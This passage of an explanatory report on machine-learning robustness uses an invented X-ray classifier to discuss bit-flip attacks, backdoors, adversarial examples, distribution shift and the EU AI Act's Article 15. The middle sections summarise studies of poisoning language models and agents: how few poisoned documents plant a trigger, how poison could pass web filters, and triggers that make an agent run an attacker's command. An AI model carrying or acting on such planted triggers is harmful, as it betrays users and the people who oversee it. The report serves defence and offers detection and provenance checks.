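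Chosen errors in a model's parameters are also much more damaging than random ones. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped only sign bits, which determine whether a parameter is positive or negative. In many of the networks they tested, up to 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but two chosen flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8 per cent. Simulating random memory faults can therefore show a developer how well a model tolerates failing hardware, but not how well it would withstand an intruder who can write to the memory.

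If developers start from a network that another company trained, errors or poison in that company's data may also affect their model. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a central server instead of pooling their data. If the three training hospitals had worked this way, a badly calibrated scanner or a malicious employee at one of them could have spoiled the shared classifier. The server can discard updates that differ too much from the others, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker can design updates that get past such rules.

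### Backdoors

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the X-ray classifier, which otherwise behaves normally but answers "no pneumonia" whenever a trigger, a small white square, appears in a corner of the image. Its accuracy over all the images it receives is:

(1 − t) · (accuracy without the square) + t · (accuracy with the square)

Here t is the share of images that contain the square. In a clean test set t is zero, so the second term disappears. The classifier gets 940 of the 1,000 original test images right whether its accuracy on images with the square is 94 per cent or zero. Testing another 10,000 clean images would not reveal the difference, because they would not contain the square either.

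### How many poisoned documents it takes

Companies train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this assumption.

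For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

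The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

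The number of documents needed may still vary somewhat with model size, since the researchers tried only three quantities and the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. A chart in Anthropic's account of the study shows that 250 documents produced a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the others. But the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text gave it no visible protection.

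This is probably because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response. By contrast, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates general damage, measured as a model's loss of quality on clean text, to the percentage of poisoned tokens rather than their number.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The study covered only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. It did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages, which turn a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a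 backdoor.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas an outside attacker would have to get them past web crawlers and quality filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments posted on public web pages would get through, by simulating the process on stored copies of pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of pages, text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation, although a developer with stricter filters would face a lower risk.

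Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With a trigger that can occur in a user's ordinary request, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent for a rare trigger that the attacker has to plant. Before the later training, the poisoned models' benchmark scores were within one point of those of clean models.

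This experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts with the rare trigger, in a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few to make it reliably take a harmful action.

The two follow-up studies found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over its competitor. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. The difference may be due to the trigger, because instruction training can more easily correct a bias that affects ordinary answers than a response to a phrase that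 never appears in the training data. Neither study tested models as large as those that companies now sell.

### Five checks

The X-ray developers should start by recording where every image, label and software component came from and who has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agency NSA and partners in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a cryptographically signed log that people can add to but not edit. It also recommends hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes its hash, so a hash can reveal a damaged parameter whether a memory fault or an intruder caused the damage. The developers should compute hashes from the parameters in memory as well as from the file on disk, since an attacker may change only the copy in memory. But hashes and signatures show only that data have not changed since someone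 signed them, and the data may already have been wrong or poisoned by then.

The second check is a label audit, in which radiologists reread a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If they find 15 wrong labels among 500, the error rate is about 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.5. But if an attacker has planted only ten wrong labels among the 10,000, a sample of 500 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them. The 100 wrong labels concentrated on bedridden patients would be much easier to find if the developers sampled that group separately. A label audit will not find altered images whose labels are correct.

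The developers can then train the classifier several times with all the data and several times leaving out each hospital's images in turn. They repeat each run because results vary a little by chance. If accuracy on a trusted test set rises when they leave out one hospital's images, that hospital's data need a closer look. This comparison can reveal widespread errors, accidental or deliberate, but it will usually miss a backdoor because a backdoored model does just as well on clean images.

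Multiple training runs can also limit the influence of any one image. Suppose the developers use a fixed rule to divide the training set into 50 non-overlapping parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. If 35 answer "pneumonia" and 15 answer "no pneumonia", an attacker has to change ten votes to produce a tie. Each altered image affects only one model, so altering nine or fewer cannot change the result. This guarantee holds whether the cause is a mistake or an attack, but each model learns from only 200 images and will be less accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one such method can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy, because many useful features occur in only a few examples.

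The fourth check is to search the finished model for triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis, which checks the parameters for statistical anomalies, is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. It needs more computing power and was arguably the more successful method.

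Both methods have trouble with weak backdoors. In one round of tests on language models, the best detectors from four teams identified every backdoored model when the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. Weaker triggers made little difference in an earlier round on question answering, so a detector's result on one type of model may not apply to another. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like one trained honestly. A hospital that buys a trained classifier therefore can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting it, and has to partly trust the supplier.

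Finally, developers should restrict who can change the data, the labels, the training code and the stored model. This prevents some accidental edits and attacks, but it cannot stop an authorised employee from misusing their access, or an outsider from poisoning a public source before the developers collect data from it. Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend controls on what a finished agent can do, such as requiring a person to approve risky commands. For the X-ray classifier, the equivalent would be to have a radiologist read the image independently.

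### When accident and attack look the same

Even a successful search for triggers may not show whether anyone planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet's training set and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared on them. The researchers also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in a classifier trained on the original data. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. Reese and colleagues report that such "natural trojans" repeatedly caused false alarms in TrojAI.

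Suppose the X-ray developers find 40 images from one hospital that all show the same small metal marker and have the label "no pneumonia", although 30 of the patients had the disease. The same account uploaded all 40. Someone may have left a form on its default setting or planted a backdoor. Either way, the classifier may now treat the marker as a sign of health, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it. To test whether the marker affects the classifier, the developers can add it to X-rays that the classifier correctly labels "pneumonia" and count how many labels change.

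In both cases, the developers keep copies of the images and logs as evidence, correct the labels, train a new classifier from scratch and repeat the test with the marker. They should not just try to remove the association from the old classifier, because Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a trojan as an unsolved problem.

The cause matters more for deciding where else to look. A default setting would have affected other uploads made with the same form, so the developers can check those. An attacker could have hidden something different elsewhere, so the developers would have to revoke the account's access and examine everything the account could change, including code and stored parameters. If they cannot determine the cause from the logs, they should do both searches before the hospital uses the new classifier.

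## What a result on one kind shows about the other

The invented X-ray classifier was 88 per cent accurate on the fourth hospital's new scanner but at most 31 per cent accurate under attack, so passing one kind of test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A weaker link between results could still save testers work, since shift tests need newly labelled images and attack tests need specialists, whereas anyone can add random noise to images that already have labels. Researchers have found several such links, but most hold in only one direction or for only some shifts.

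### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are to be expected, given how often classifiers fail on randomly corrupted images. They start by treating the n pixel values of a correctly classified image as the coordinates of a point. In their simplified picture, the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, is a flat plane at distance d from that point, and everything beyond it is an error.

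Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Most of the total shift runs parallel to the plane and has no effect on the answer. Only the part that points straight at the plane matters. In any single direction, Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier fails when the shift in that direction exceeds d, so its error rate in noise is:

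μ = Φ(−d/σ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below t. Solving for the distance gives:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and an error rate μ of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length is about 38.8, some 170 times the distance to the boundary. In an image with only three values, the typical length would be 0.17, and the noise would usually not reach the boundary. The large number of values in an image therefore explains how a classifier can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a tiny, deliberately chosen change.

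Real networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula works on them. They found the noise level at which a model failed on 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an image, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction, but the formula can be badly wrong for a single image. One ImageNet model labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle", from which the formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that label. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but one allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

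A second argument, based on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model fails on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender. But the theorem only bounds distances from the noisy copies, so it gives no guarantee about the original image.

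Errors in noise are therefore good evidence that an attacker can find errors nearby, but a lack of them is very weak evidence that an attacker can't. Suppose each of the invented X-rays has 224 by 224 pixels, with one grey value per pixel. A tester makes 1,000 copies of one X-ray, adding random noise of up to two grey levels to each. If the classifier gets them all right, its error rate in such noise is probably below 0.3 per cent. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2 levels, so the formula puts a flat boundary at least 3.2 levels from the X-ray. But an attacker who changes all 50,176 pixels by two levels moves the image by 2 × √50,176, or 448 levels. The noise test rules out errors in only a small part of that range, which is why noise made the classifier misread ten X-rays and the two attacks made it misread 630.

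Noise is more useful for checking whether a defence works at all. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that Athalye and colleagues had defeated, including random resizing and JPEG compression, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence greatly improves accuracy under attack but not in noise, it may only be hiding the gradients from the attack. At least one defence is an exception. The handwritten-digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues withstands small changes to each pixel, but in heavy noise it was 78.2 per cent accurate, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier. It appears to turn each pixel nearly pure black or white, so its decision boundary is far from flat. A poor result in noise is therefore a reason to test a defence with stronger attacks, but doesn't by itself show that the defence fails.

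### Turning noise tests into certificates

Noise tests can prove that a system resists attack if the system uses noise to produce its answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most frequent answer.

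Suppose there are two labels, and f answers "pneumonia" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g's answer stays the same under every alteration with a straight-line length below:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take an arbitrary alteration δ and consider every classifier f that answers "pneumonia" on a share p of the noisy copies. The one that δ misleads most easily has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, δ lowers the share of "pneumonia" answers to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The formula is the same as the earlier one for a flat boundary, with μ = 1 − p. Ford and colleagues used flatness as an approximation, but here it is the worst case, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of f's boundary. With more than two labels, R is half of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B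 are the shares of the most frequent answer and the runner-up.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent answer, then another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for its share. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1 per cent. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

If the X-ray developers did this with σ = 0.25, and f answered "pneumonia" on 99,000 of 100,000 copies, the lower limit for p would be about 0.989 and R would be about 0.57. A change of that length, spread evenly over 50,176 pixels, is about 0.65 grey levels per pixel. The developers' claim about attacks allows changes of two grey levels per pixel, which requires an R of 1.76. Even if f gave the same answer on all 100,000 copies, R would be about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. To reach 1.76, the developers would need a σ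 of at least 0.46, which is nearly half the range from black to white. Noise that heavy could hide the faint shadows that are signs of pneumonia.

The ImageNet results show the same conflict. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67 per cent of unaltered images, and Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, they could certify 12 per cent at a radius of 3, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44 per cent. The underlying classifier f also has to train on noisy images, because it would otherwise classify them poorly.

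This kind of certificate helps little with distribution shift. If the new scanner makes every pixel 20 levels brighter, the image moves by a length of about 17.6, far beyond any of these radii.

### From adversarial training to image corruptions

If a model's errors on noisy images are related to its adversarial examples, training it to resist attacks should also help it classify corrupted images more accurately. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C.

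| Images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Errors relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 0.46 |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 0.53 |
| Brightness | 95% | 87% | 2.55 |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 2.73 |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77% | 81% | 1.08 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by four points, but its result on the benchmark's own score, in the last column, was 8 per cent worse than that of ordinary training. The benchmark scores errors relative to those of the ordinary model, which rarely fails on brightened images, so an extra eight errors in a hundred on those images worsen the score considerably. Whether adversarial training "improves corruption robustness" in the same model therefore depends on which average is used.

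Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting images into wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across an image, like gradual shading, and high-frequency waves carry the fine detail. Noise affects the high frequencies much more than fog or a loss of contrast does. The researchers tested models by adding single wave patterns to images. They found that an adversarially trained model was much less sensitive to high frequencies than an ordinary model, but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. The model had apparently learned to ignore fine detail, where most attacks on ordinary models have their effect, and to rely more on broad shading.

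The explanation does not fully account for one of the researchers' own results. When they trained a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. They suspect that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images carry more of their information in the low ones. Training on a varied mixture of image transformations worked better than training on either noise or attacks, with an average accuracy of 86 per cent, even after the researchers removed the brightness and contrast changes that also appear in the benchmark.

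The effect of adversarial training on accuracy on corrupted images also depends on the training budget. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, point out that earlier studies had used published robust models without adjusting the budget. They trained their own CIFAR-10 models with a range of budgets. Accuracy on corrupted images was 74.5 per cent with ordinary training, 82.7 per cent with a budget of 1 level out of 255, and 73.8 per cent with 8 levels, the budget that the RobustBench ranking uses. At the larger budget, the model loses so much ordinary accuracy that its accuracy on corrupted images falls as well. The model that best resists attacks is therefore a poor choice when corruption is the main concern.

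The gain nearly disappeared on larger photographs. On 100 classes from ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5 per cent to 47.7 when the attack was limited by its largest change to any pixel value, and to 48.4 when it was limited by straight-line distance. Fog and reduced contrast still hurt accuracy more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues did slightly better by adding Gaussian noise to half the training images and leaving the rest clean. This gave 85.0 per cent accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 83.4 for the best adversarially trained model in their main comparison. The benchmark favours this method, however, because its corruptions include noise.

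Results also vary between sets of corruptions. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested leading models from the CIFAR-10-C ranking on other corrupted datasets and found that no model did best on all of them.

Adversarial training with a small budget might help the X-ray developers' classifier with grainy images from a low radiation dose, but it could easily do harm if the new scanner changes brightness or contrast. The developers can check with little effort by running the retrained classifier on the 1,000 X-rays they have already collected from the fourth hospital.

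### Whether robust accuracy survives a shift

A hospital may also want to know how well a model resists attacks on images from its own scanner. Most studies measure robust accuracy only on images from the training distribution. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models against attacks on images under 23 distribution shifts, and against six types of attack that the models had not been trained to resist. The study ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

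Models lost much of their resistance to attack when the images were shifted, but those that were more robust on the original images were also more robust on the shifted ones. Li and colleagues reported that this relation was almost perfectly linear. Croce and colleagues had seen a similar pattern earlier, but only for three shifts and 39 models with closely related architectures.

A tester can therefore use robust accuracy on the original images to choose between models, but should expect that accuracy to fall after a shift. The invented classifier has a robust accuracy of 31 per cent on X-rays from the three training hospitals, but its developers have no reason to expect 31 per cent at the fourth. To predict the new figure, they would need a line fitted to results from X-ray models, and such a line may not exist, as with the Camelyon17 tissue images. Attacking a few hundred of the fourth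 hospital's X-rays would be more reliable.

### How adversarial training can favour spurious features

Corruptions such as noise and blur affect everything in an image. Many real shifts instead break the link between a spurious feature and the right answer, as when a new hospital does not use the old hospital's markers. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to such a shift.

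Their theory concerns a linear model, which predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of features. Core features determine Y, and spurious features merely correlate with them. If θ is the list of weights, adversarial training minimises:

E[(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)²]

The first term is the ordinary error, where ⟨X, θ⟩ is the model's prediction. The second is the furthest an attacker with budget ε can push that prediction. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to the input, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If it limits how much any single input coordinate can change, ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

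When a linear model has one core and one spurious feature that are always equal in the training data, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions on that data as weights of ½ and ½. An attacker who can move the input a straight-line distance of up to ε can change the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide that distance between two features. Adversarial training therefore selects the second model, which uses the spurious feature. If the two features are no longer equal at a new hospital, half of that model's prediction depends on the spurious one.

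Under a largest-change budget, the attacker can change both features by the full ε, so both models' predictions move by ε and neither model has an advantage. Relying on the spurious feature becomes an advantage if that feature has a larger scale. If it is always three times the core feature, a model can make the same predictions with a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone, and the attacker can then move the prediction by only ε/3. The invented X-rays could easily have this problem. A change of two grey levels is enough to blur a faint shadow but hardly dims a bright metal marker, so training a classifier to resist two-level attacks favors relying on the marker.

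Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models, covering two network sizes, two norms and five budgets for each norm. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to ordinary accuracy. ObjectNet consists of photos of household objects that people took in their homes from unusual angles. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell by more than the loss of ordinary accuracy would explain.

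Pasting objects onto new backgrounds isolates the effect of a spurious background, which ObjectNet can't do because it also changes angles. In one such experiment, a model adversarially trained with a large L2 budget lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class, compared with 9.7 per cent for an ordinarily trained model. Nine of the ten models trained with an L2 budget depended more on backgrounds than the ordinary ones did, compared with five of the ten trained with an L∞ budget, a difference that fits the theory.

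A spurious feature can also inflate robust accuracy. In one experiment, CIFAR-10 images had a faint red or green tint that depended mostly on the class. The more closely the tint followed the class, the more accurate the trained model was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. Developers of an X-ray model should therefore mask any markers in the images and repeat the attack test. If robust accuracy falls sharply, part of it came from the markers and will not carry over to hospitals that don't use them.

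### When perturbations help under shift

The trade-off is not inevitable. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identify two conditions under which training on attacked data reduces or increases accuracy after a spurious correlation breaks.

The strength of the spurious correlation, written ζ (zeta), is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 0.5, the feature carries no information about the label. At 0.95, a model that used only this feature would classify 95% of the training examples correctly, leaving few errors for training to correct.

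Feature separability, written m, measures how easily a classifier can tell the two classes apart using one feature. In the paper's model, the values of each feature form two bell-shaped clusters. If the clusters are centred on +1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 1, m is 1. A classifier that uses only this feature is then right about 84 per cent of the time, provided the feature always agrees with the label. If the centres move to +2 and −2, m rises to 4 and the classifier is right about 98 per cent of the time.

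Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change as the model learns. Wang and colleagues simplify it to two stages. They train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, both ℓ∞ perturbations (measured by the largest change) and ℓ2 perturbations (measured by straight-line distance) lowered accuracy on the new data. Small ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit.

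This doesn't contradict Moayeri and colleagues, who used larger budgets and also found that largest-change attacks do harm only under certain conditions. But Wang and colleagues' experiments use only synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. Standard adversarial training gave matching results on the same data, so the two-stage simplification is probably sound. The harder problem is that nobody has a good way to measure separability in real images. The X-ray developers can count how often the marker agrees with the diagnosis, but they can only guess whether the marker is easier for a network to learn than the shadow. A bright marker that nearly always agrees with the diagnosis looks like the harmful case.

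### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a large pretrained model instead of training their own. Good performance under distribution shift is little evidence that such a model will resist attack. For example, *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes the image model CLIP as generalising well across tasks and domains but highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

Making CLIP resist attacks can make it worse at handling natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images. The tasks were classification, marking out objects in images and answering questions about pictures, all with difficult natural variation. The fine-tuned version did worse in most cases.

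How a model is fine-tuned affects its accuracy under distribution shift. *LORE* (2025) tested two fine-tuned versions of CLIP on ImageNet-C. The version tuned with a method called FARE lost substantial accuracy, while the version tuned with the paper's own method lost much less and beat the original CLIP on some corruptions, such as JPEG compression. *AGFT* (2026) reports that another fine-tuning method did better than its own on ImageNet, the dataset used for tuning, but worse on two shifted versions of ImageNet.

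The losses may occur because a short round of fine-tuning on ImageNet overwrites some of what the model learned from far more varied data. *Double Visual Defense* avoids this by using attacked images from the start of pretraining, and reports much higher robustness with no loss of CLIP's ability to handle new tasks. Few hospitals could afford to repeat this pretraining, so they would depend on a supplier to do it. Researchers also have an incentive to show their own methods at their best, so the comparison in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* is more persuasive evidence about the fine-tuned models already in use than the three papers that propose methods.

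There is little evidence on language models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) paired scores on adversarial and shifted benchmarks for three models and fitted a line to each model's scores. The slope was roughly zero for LLaMA2-7B, negative for LLaMA2-13B and positive for Mixtral-8x7B. The paper suggests that size and architecture both matter but calls this conclusion "not definite". Three models are too few to separate the two influences, and all three are far less capable than current ones. Until someone repeats the comparison with newer models, a company whose assistant copes well with unfamiliar topics has no basis for inferring that the assistant also resists prompt injection.

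### Which inferences hold

The table sets out the inferences a tester might want to make and the conditions under which they hold.

| Result | Possible inference | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes errors in Gaussian noise | Small chosen alterations will also cause errors | Usually. The distance formula is a fair guide if the decision boundary is nearly flat, but can be far off for a single image |
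| The model makes no errors in noise | The model resists attack | No, unless the system is a smoothed classifier, and then only for alterations shorter than the certified radius |
| A defence brings no improvement in noise | Its reported resistance to attack is doubtful | As a warning only, since a model with an unusual boundary can be an exception |
| High robust accuracy | High accuracy on corrupted images | Sometimes for noise and blur, mainly with small training budgets. Often the reverse for fog and contrast |
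| High robust accuracy | High accuracy at a new site | No. Accuracy may be lower if the model relies on a spurious feature that the new site lacks |
| One model has higher robust accuracy than another on the original images | It will also resist attacks better on shifted images | Usually, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, but both figures are likely to fall |
| High accuracy under shift | The model resists attack | No. CLIP is a counterexample |

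## Matching tests to duties under the EU AI Act

Good results under distribution shift are little evidence of resistance to attack, and vice versa, so a developer has to test for both. In the European Union this will also be a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

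The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, machinery and toys. The second is systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement, where a system can put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at significant risk. The hypothetical X-ray classifier would most likely come under Annex I, as a medical device.

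### When Article 15 applies

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, providers must comply with these duties from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Under the original timetable, every part of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The EU postponed the duties through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of that law, attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and of national arrangements for checking compliance.

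The later date applies to medical devices, and the amendment may also reduce the duties that apply to them. It allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products already covered by equally protective legislation listed in Section A of Annex I, where the original Act lists medical-device law. The Commission would have to name the products and requirements, and the level of protection may not fall. Devices remain subject to the requirements unless the Commission uses this power, so the X-ray developers should prepare to meet Article 15 by August 2028.

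### What each paragraph covers

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* covers accidents in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

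Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must be able to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. "Model poisoning" here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. An intruder's changes to the parameters of the finished X-ray classifier fall outside that definition, but the general duty at the start of the paragraph still covers them.

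Nolte and colleagues match what researchers call non-adversarial robustness to "robustness" in the Act, and adversarial robustness to part of "cybersecurity". The rest of cybersecurity includes protection against attacks that need not cause a wrong answer, such as stealing a model's parameters or overloading a server until it stops responding.

"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. The phrase could refer to ordinary coding errors, but then the same bug would come under both paragraphs. Nolte and colleagues argue that it should mean flaws that let somebody exploit a weakness specific to AI, because the phrase ends a list of attacks.

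Paragraph 4 less clearly covers distribution shift, because a new scanner that works properly is not an error or a fault, and neither is a pneumonia epidemic. But Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations" to the examples of what a system should withstand, and paragraph 1 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. A provider whose classifier fails on every new scanner would struggle to argue that it meets both.

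### How attacks moved from robustness to cybersecurity

The Commission first made this division in its 2021 draft of the Act, which separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and assigned attacks to cybersecurity. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission had published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Nolte and colleagues point out that the guidelines' principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attack but did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 white paper still listed resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy".

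Recital 27 of the final Act, which summarises the 2019 guidelines, still uses "technical robustness" in the older sense that includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues consider this a remnant of the drafting process. That is plausible, since the articles divide the subject consistently and recitals, unlike articles, are not strictly binding.

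The older meaning is also still used outside the Act. *Lost in Vagueness*, which also analyses the Act's robustness requirement, treats adversarial robustness as one of its two main categories. It cites an international standard on the quality of AI systems that lists adversarial data among the threats to robustness. A supplier who promises a hospital that a classifier is "robust as required by the AI Act" may therefore mean paragraph 4 alone or both paragraphs, and the hospital should ask which.

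### How much resilience is enough

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by reading "as resilient as possible" as the definition of "appropriate". Articles 8 and 9 limit the duty. Article 8 takes into account the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some remaining risk and provides for a balance between requirements.

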